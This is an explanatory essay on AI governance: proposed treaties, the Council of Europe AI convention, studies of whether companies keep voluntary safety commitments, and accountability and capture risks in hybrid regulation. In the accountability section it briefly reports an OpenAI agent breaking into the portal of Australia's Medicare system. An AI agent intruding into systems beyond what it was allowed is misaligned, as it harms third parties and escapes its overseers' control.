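People who call for an "IAEA for AI" use the treaty comparison to justify inspections. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need a body like the IAEA, and Altman returned to the idea in February 2026. On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led global body that included China. He argued that the American lead in AI was an opportunity to create one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

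The IAEA checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council. Inspectors also enter privately owned plants under the agency's agreement with the state.

The nuclear system fits AI badly in two ways. First, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only what they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would instead have to concentrate on the United States and China, which have the most capable models. Second, a trained model can be copied, unlike a stock of uranium. Bremmer and Suleyman reject the nuclear comparison because AI is much easier to copy and steal and because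 companies control it. They also point out that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. They still recommend using arms control methods to monitor chips and data centres.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have worked out a detailed plan for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and govern it at first through a two-member executive council. The agreement would divide training runs by the total number of computing operations:

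- Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The upper limit is strict. It is a tenth of the amount of computing at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models. The states could change the limits later, because better methods get more out of each operation.

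States would enforce the limits by first finding existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then gather the chips in monitored data centres, track new ones from the factory and check whether anyone was using them for banned training. The agreement would also prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence with less computing power. This ban may be the hardest part to verify, because a few researchers with a new idea are much less visible than a data centre.

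Miotti also supports an international ban and wants a "trust but verify" regime like those for nuclear weapons. His best argument is that the most advanced chips still depend on TSMC and ASML and that satellites can detect the largest data centres. He also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is weaker evidence that treaties work, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968 and fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint.

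Politics is a bigger obstacle than technology, at least for now. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information. Inspectors would learn less from monitoring chips than from inspecting weights, but they would still have to learn enough to tell a training run from ordinary use.

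Under Lehane's version, China would also have to join a body led by its main rival, whereas the institute's plan gives the two countries equal places on the council. China seems unlikely to prefer the junior role unless it fears falling much further behind.

The Chatham House paper says a serious AI accident might break the deadlock, so it recommends drafting treaties in advance. The response to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 is an encouraging precedent for acting quickly. By that September, states had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond.

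Under both the institute's plan and Miotti's, states would be the parties and would regulate companies through domestic law. The comparison with treaties is strongest for these two plans because both would be actual treaties.

### How Europe's AI treaty reaches companies

A binding AI treaty already exists, although it was not yet in force in September 2026. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The Council's 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Civil society groups and academics took part in the discussions, but only states and the EU can become parties.

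The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must take legislative or other measures that match a risk's severity and likelihood, as Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reports. A state must apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies working for them. It must also address the risks from other private companies, but can choose to do so by applying those rules or by taking "other appropriate measures".

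Some press accounts are unclear on this point. SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* describes businesses as having a duty to manage the risks themselves. A business would have that duty only if national or EU law imposed it. If a state joined the convention and then did nothing about a dangerous AI company, only the state would be breaking the convention.

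During negotiations over the convention, three industry groups, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance, wrote to Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state. They urged him not to support binding requirements for private companies, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had earlier written to ask him to oppose exemptions for companies.

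The trade groups warned against surrendering regulatory authority to an unelected European body. This objection was weak, because the convention would bind the United States only if the country ratified it, and American lawmakers would still write the rules for American companies. The final clause was a compromise under which states can't ignore private companies but don't have to apply the convention's own rules to them. The letter may have contributed to that compromise, though the American delegation had reportedly favoured a narrow treaty anyway.

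The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have all signed the convention, but by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), after the European Parliament backed it by 455 votes to 101. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe.

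Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it mainly lets governments express support for regulating AI. Once it takes effect, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out, but the conference will have no power to impose penalties.

In 2026 the Council of Europe also signed a "framework cooperation agreement" with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI. Despite the similar name, the agreement can't be a treaty like the Framework Convention, because Microsoft is neither a state nor an international organisation.

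Because the convention lets parties choose their measures, they could even return to voluntary pledges. If the United States ratified it, an administration that opposed regulation might present the Accord as one of the convention's "other appropriate measures". Other parties could object that a pledge without penalties doesn't satisfy the convention's purpose, but they would have no court to take the dispute to.

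## Do companies keep the commitments they sign?

Companies tend to keep the parts of a commitment that cost little or that customers can easily see, and to neglect the expensive parts that outsiders can't check. The evidence on frontier AI covers only a few years and mostly concerns what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Studies of older industries are more informative because researchers could compare companies that signed with those that didn't, and some found that the signatories did worse.

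### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined too. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts
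- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail
- give priority to research on AI's risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

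The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else on the market in July 2023. Read literally, this let a company release a model equal to GPT-4 without testing it. The September version closed much of this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments presumably still stand.

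In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point for a question only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored all the answers separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

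The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models, and a company has good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The average of 34% on rewards for reporting flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward attracts no reports if nobody knows about it. The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but it is inflated because companies that made no models of that kind got points automatically.

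The study measures public disclosure, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only the commitment on public reports obliged them to publish what they had done. A company might get several points for a well-written web page but none for excellent security that it kept secret. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

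The study also does not show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding set of promises, announced by the British and South Korean governments. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In the framework, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's database of AI policies, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company would set thresholds above which a model's risks were intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and "not develop or deploy"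 a model at all if it couldn't. The company chose the thresholds itself, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published frameworks, suggests that ten of the 16 companies had published one by about the time of the French summit, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices without dealing with severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also checked the contents and found that ten of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. Ten companies therefore kept the commitment if an incomplete framework counts, and six if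 it does not.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the 20 still had no framework at the end of 2025. One of the six, Mistral, has since had to write a framework under the EU's code, so regulators may have seen a document that the public hasn't.

Some developers have also been slow to provide the access they promised. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Almost six months later, three of them had not yet given the British testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

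The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public as an experimental version in March 2025 but published no safety results until about three weeks later. The first report was short, and Google added to it at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google told TIME that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

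Both sides can find support in the text, and no court or agency had the job of deciding who was right. The signatories promised "public transparency" about their risk assessments and an explanation of how outsiders take part, but the text doesn't set a deadline for reporting on a particular model or say whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Still, a report published three weeks after a release comes too late to help anyone object to it. The White House commitments, which Google had also signed, call more clearly for reports on "all new significant model public releases".

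xAI's conduct is harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues report that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the kind of report that its own framework promised. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

### What the ratings measure

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high, but most companies could have done much better using existing practices. A company that copied the best one on each criterion would have scored 54%.

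The companies lost many points for vague wording. In their frameworks, they often write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing, without making clear who can order it. Seven of the 12 didn't mention internal audits. The ratings cover only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could score well without keeping its promises. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

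The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from highly advanced AI.

| Signatory of the Accord | White House commitments, evidence to the end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
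|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The three columns measure different things, so a row doesn't show a company getting worse over time. The institute's grades partly reflect its own politics. It campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. The reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential.

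The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

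### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would now hold back only if it judged the risk of catastrophe serious and had a significant lead over its competitors.

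Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also said its tests were less clear than it had hoped, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that governments had done little to bind the rest of the industry, and that some safeguards, such as protection against hackers working for a powerful state, were probably beyond any single company. It replaced the old promise with a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

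The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could have made it just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise anyway. A pledge to pause is useful mainly when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew this one as those reasons were getting stronger. If every developer makes its caution depend on what its rivals do, they can all lower their standards together, a danger Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out.

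Anthropic announced and explained the new policy, as the Seoul commitments require. But in Seoul it had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, and that promise has no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. Anthropic could reply that the text lets signatories change their approach, but on that reading a company would be able to escape any part of the promise by publishing an explanation.

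Anthropic could still hold back a model, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview that spring, but it now decided case by case, and outsiders had no rule to judge its decisions by. The Future of Life Institute has asked the company to restore its earlier commitment.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership from 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In the early years they assessed their own progress, and the association didn't expel anyone for falling short.

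Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the public register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's pollution with the level expected for its size and industry. Members polluted more than comparable companies and, after the programme began, improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work.

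The register relies on companies' own estimates, and this kind of comparison can't completely rule out that other differences between members and outsiders explain the result. But later research with a different method supports the same conclusion. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by how toxic it was, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

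The same two economists found in a companion study that Responsible Care reduced industrial accidents by about two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore had good reason to follow the programme's advice on explosions even though nobody enforced it.

Frontier AI poses risks both to its developers and to others. A developer loses valuable property if its model weights are stolen, so it has a strong motive to protect them. The low disclosure scores for weight security may therefore understate what companies do. When a developer's agents break into another company's computers, much of the damage falls on the other company, so a voluntary promise is less likely to prevent such a break-in.

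### Promises with and without inspectors

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. Members must report on their progress, but the UN doesn't verify the reports. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members and non-members among roughly 3,000 American companies between 2000 and 2010 in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015). Members improved on superficial measures, such as having policies, but did worse than non-members on costly ones. The comparison used ratings from a firm that advises investors, so it depends on that firm's judgement of what companies did.

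In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. Plants that committed to do this were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors.

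Plants that committed under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to follow through than plants that committed without one. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to keep their promise. Regular inspections therefore seem to work better than threatening companies into signing, and voluntary commitments work worst for the companies that most need to change.

### Who chooses to sign

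The effect of signing a commitment is hard to measure because companies choose whether to sign, which creates selection effects. A careful company may sign because it already does what the document asks, and its good record then makes the commitment look effective. The commitment can also look useless or harmful if careless companies sign it to improve their reputations.

A before-and-after comparison doesn't solve the problem. Suppose signatories cut their pollution from 100 tonnes to 90, while similar companies that didn't sign cut theirs from 100 to 80. The signatories could truthfully announce a 10% cut, even though the other companies had cut twice as much.

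Something similar happened with the EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991. The agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995, and industry reached the target a year early. But the EPA measured progress from 1988, so it counted three years of reductions from before the programme began. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) concluded that an existing downward trend explained the fall and that joining the programme had made no clear difference.

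The design of a programme also affects who joins. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four programmes run by American trade associations. Heavier polluters tended to join Responsible Care, but a forestry programme that expelled companies for breaking its rules attracted relatively clean ones.

Studies like these are almost impossible for frontier AI, because there are so few developers and most of the leading ones have signed some commitment. The index allows a rough comparison among lower-ranked companies, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Of two that signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) scored 0.88 and Mistral scored 0.33. Of two that didn't, Alibaba scored 0.87 and DeepSeek scored 0.47. Signing didn't guarantee a better grade, but we can't tell whether it had any effect from four companies working under different national laws.

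### When signing has changed conduct

The studies suggest that signing a promise is more likely to change what a company does when the promise is precise, an outsider checks whether the company keeps it, and breaking it has consequences. It also helps if keeping the promise protects the company's own property or staff. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what would count as evidence of success, fit each company's business and lead to a public report, for example after six months.

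| Condition | Seoul commitments | The Accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider could tell whether a company kept its promise | For publishing a framework, yes; for staying below a threshold, only if the company defined it clearly | For hiring an auditor, yes; for "robust" controls, no | For most procedures, yes; the company still decides which risks are acceptable |
| Someone independent checks | Not required | An auditor that the company chooses | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office |
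| The public sees the results | Yes, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive information | Not required | Only in part; the full reports go to the AI Office |
| Breaking the promise has a cost | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, and possibly an FTC case if the company misled customers | Possible fines and market restrictions if the company has also broken the AI Act |

The EU code comes closest to meeting these conditions, although the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the rules behind it. The Accord lacks the close public supervision that made self-policing work better at American factories. It is too early to judge whether the six companies will keep the Accord, since their first deadline is 31 December 2026.

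Laws have begun to penalize companies for breaking some of their voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute noticed that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. California's SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval.

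## Does sharing power with companies weaken democratic accountability?

Sharing power with companies weakens democratic accountability when it replaces a law, or when voters and legislators can't find out what officials and companies have agreed. It can strengthen accountability where companies would otherwise decide alone. The American arrangements of 2026 have let some officials learn more about frontier models but have given Congress and the public few ways to question how anyone uses that knowledge.

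### Who can question whom

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister who has to answer questions in parliament, and can lose office over the answers, is accountable in this sense.

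Bovens also gives three reasons to want accountability. It lets voters control people who use public power, it prevents abuse of that power, and it helps organisations learn from mistakes. A frank but confidential audit could help an AI company learn a great deal from its mistakes without giving voters any control over the company.

Hybrid governance involves at least two accountability relationships. The company answers to whoever oversees it, and the overseer should answer to the public.

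| Arrangement | Who questions the company | What they can do to it | Who questions them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | A committee of the company's own board | Demand changes, as far as the company's owners allow | Shareholders |
| Government review before release | CAISI and other federal agencies | Advise it; they need another law to stop a release | The president; Congress and the courts, if they can get the records |
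| The EU code | The AI Office | Fines and market restrictions, through the Commission and under the AI Act | The European Parliament and the Court of Justice |
| A licensed private regulator, in Ball's plan | The private regulator | Withdraw its protection from lawsuits | The commission that licenses the regulator |
| A jointly run body | Directors, some of whom the companies may choose | Whatever the voting rules allow | Congress and the courts, in Belfield's version |

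The Accord has the weakest forum. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the companies' reports. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He didn't name them or explain what they could do. The following week he announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders are officials of his administration.

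A jointly run body has a different weakness. If the government's directors vote to release a model, officials from the same government may later have to investigate that decision, and they will have a reason to be lenient.

### Bypassing Congress and the public

Critics of the Accord object that a president and six companies settled among themselves a matter that affects everyone. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The psychologist Gary Marcus paraphrased part of the Accord as "We agree not to give the public a voice," as quoted in Nautilus. Görgen writes that self-regulation, until then a bet by the companies, had become state policy.

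The public seems to have wanted something stricter. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed tighter limits on AI (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

The best reply is that the Accord took no power away from anyone. Companies don't need permission from Congress to hire auditors, and Congress remained free to pass a law the next day. A voluntary pledge can also come before stronger measures. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's 2023 pledge, says in Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) that the people who wrote it knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, so Biden followed the pledge with an executive order.

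This answer is good legally but weaker politically. Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that members of Congress had already introduced bills with mandatory safeguards, while Speaker Johnson called for voluntary commitments. The Speaker has great influence over which bills the House votes on, so an agreement that gives him a reason to wait can delay a law without taking any power from Congress.

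Five weeks later, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. From January 2027 the new majority can order executives to testify and hand over documents, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. But Democrats have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and they are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Congress may therefore make the companies explain their conduct some time before it can agree on penalties.

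People outside the United States have even less say. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australians can't vote for members of Congress, so even a good American statute would not make OpenAI answer to them. For that, they would need their own law or an international agreement.

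### Secrecy and the review framework

In August the White House told the companies it briefed that it would not publish its framework for reviewing AI models before their release, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. That month Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and asked which companies were involved and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September, according to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government still refused to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

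The refusal came on 30 October with an index of the records that the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records and 60 pages:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identifies as the record about its legal authority
- 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

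The government claims that releasing the records would harm national security or reveal confidential business information, and that some contain private legal advice and internal deliberations. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a hacker could learn which weaknesses the government can detect. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts or which law allows it. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson, who said in September that although things might be unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark suggests that some of the material was not classified, yet according to the October letter, the government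 can't release any of it.

Officials could also explain the sensitive parts to a smaller group, such as the intelligence committees of Congress, which regularly hear classified evidence in closed sessions. TechRadar describes Congress as uninformed too, so the administration was withholding the framework even from people who could have questioned it safely.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the officials left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published. Companies that attended the briefings can prepare for a review, while the others may not know enough to decide whether to take part.

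### How capture works

The economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why regulators often serve the industries they oversee. A rule can be worth a lot of money to a few companies, so they hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns. Each member of the public has too little at stake to follow the subject, and politicians respond to those who lobby and contribute.

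Suppose, with invented numbers, that weakening a safety rule would save five AI developers $200 million each and cost 340 million Americans $5 each. The public would lose $1.7 billion and the developers would gain $1 billion. Few people would write to Congress over $5, but a developer would spend millions on lobbying to save $200 million.

Stigler thought that companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new airline to compete on the main American routes since its creation in 1938. According to Baker Botts, Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has similarly warned that AI companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them like a "moat".

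*Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article from AI Central, applies this argument to the Accord. If Congress turns the four layers into law, the six companies will have written the rules, and they already have most of the staff and committees that the rules require, while smaller developers would have to start from nothing. This is a prediction about a law that doesn't exist yet, and legislators could avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies, as Illinois did in its audit law.

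Capture can happen without bribery, because an official who hopes to work for an AI company one day has a reason not to annoy it. People do move between government and AI companies. Sanger notes that Buchanan, for example, has consulted for Anthropic and other companies. Buchanan still wants the federal government to act again on AI, so a person's clients are only a rough guide to their views.

Regulators also get much of their information from the companies' engineers and may come to see risks as those engineers do. Voluntary testing makes this dependence worse. CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so its staff know that the developer may respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. The EU's AI Office has less reason to worry because it can demand access by law.

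Supporters of hybrid governance can fairly answer that ordinary regulators can be captured too. The Civil Aeronautics Board was already a public agency, so moving power from companies to officials would not by itself have helped companies that wanted to compete with the established airlines. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), argue that critics often allege capture on thin evidence and that it is usually a matter of degree. Still, an industry normally has to win officials over before it can influence their rules. Companies that hold seats on the regulator or write its standards already have that influence, so a hybrid needs stronger protection against capture than an ordinary agency does.

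### Pressure without a statute

Informal arrangements can also give the government too much power over companies. A developer may find it hard to refuse when officials ask for voluntary cooperation, because the same administration buys software, controls exports and decides whom to investigate.

*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) questioned in July whether the new reviews would really be voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Allen goes further, writing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes beyond the public evidence, since June's executive order describes the reviews as voluntary, but outsiders can't check the claim against the framework.

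The government's treatment of Anthropic is a real example of this concern. After the company refused to drop its limits on military use, the Defense Department named it a "supply-chain risk". Gabriela Ramos notes in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* that this label is typically for foreign entities that threaten national security. A federal judge later found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

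When officials pressure companies in private, it is also hard for voters to know whom to blame. Suppose an official calls a developer and suggests delaying a model, and the company announces the delay as its own decision. A court has no order to review, and voters can't tell whether the official was trying to prevent a cyberattack or help a rival company.

The judge's ruling is the best evidence that existing law can restrain this kind of pressure. Defenders of informal pressure can also argue that it may be the only quick way to stop a dangerous release when Congress has passed no suitable law. But courts can help only a company that is willing to sue one of its most important customers, and the ruling on Anthropic came months after the designation. A statute could give officials the same power openly, with a standard they must meet, a time limit and a right of appeal.

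### What Congress can hand to private bodies

The US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to private bodies, an idea lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine. The leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned a 1935 law on the coal industry. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the limit applied to other producers too. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies regulate competitors whose interests might conflict with their own.

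Congress then passed a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, change or reject. The court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission made the final decision.

The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and a private nonprofit helps calculate how much they owe. A conservative group argued that the Federal Communications Commission had given this nonprofit the power to tax. The court disagreed by six votes to three, because the commission appoints the nonprofit's board, makes the rules and decides the final figure.

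Lower courts have considered how much control a government agency needs over a private regulator to have "the final word". In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private authority that wrote safety rules for horse racing, because the FTC could not change the authority's rules and could reject them only if they conflicted with the statute. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change them. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. These rulings matter for AI because the leading labs say they have modelled their Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA.

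A federal law giving private AI regulators binding authority would therefore be safest if a public agency could rewrite their standards and review serious penalties before they took effect. Ball's plan would give the state less control, since each private body would write its own standards and the commission would audit it only periodically. If Congress adopted the plan, developers would have trouble objecting because joining would be voluntary. Someone who lost the right to sue because a private body had certified a model might have a stronger case, though no court has tested that argument. State laws such as California's raise similar issues, mainly under state constitutions.

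The doctrine has two important gaps. Courts mostly ask whether an agency has the legal power to overrule a private body, and pay less attention to whether it has enough staff to use that power. An agency that approves every standard because nobody there understands them could still pass this test. The doctrine's constitutional limits also don't apply to arrangements without legal force, such as the Accord, which gives the companies no public power.

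### When the alternative is no public role

These criticisms mostly compare hybrid governance with a competent public regulator, which the United States doesn't have for frontier AI. Sanger observes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it helps create. Even flawed hybrid governance may be more accountable than letting companies decide alone, if that is the realistic alternative.

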